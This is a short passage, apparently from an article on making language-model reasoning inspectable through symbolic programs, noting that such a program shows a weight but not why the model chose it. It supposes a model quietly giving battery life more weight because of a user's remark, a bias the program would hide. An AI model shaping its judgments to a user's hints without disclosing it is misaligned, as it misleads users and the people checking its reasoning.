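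She still wouldn't know why the model wrote that rule. If her remark had led it to give battery life more weight because B has the better battery, the program would show the weight but not the reason for it. Young also notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols, and people often use language models for such reasoning.
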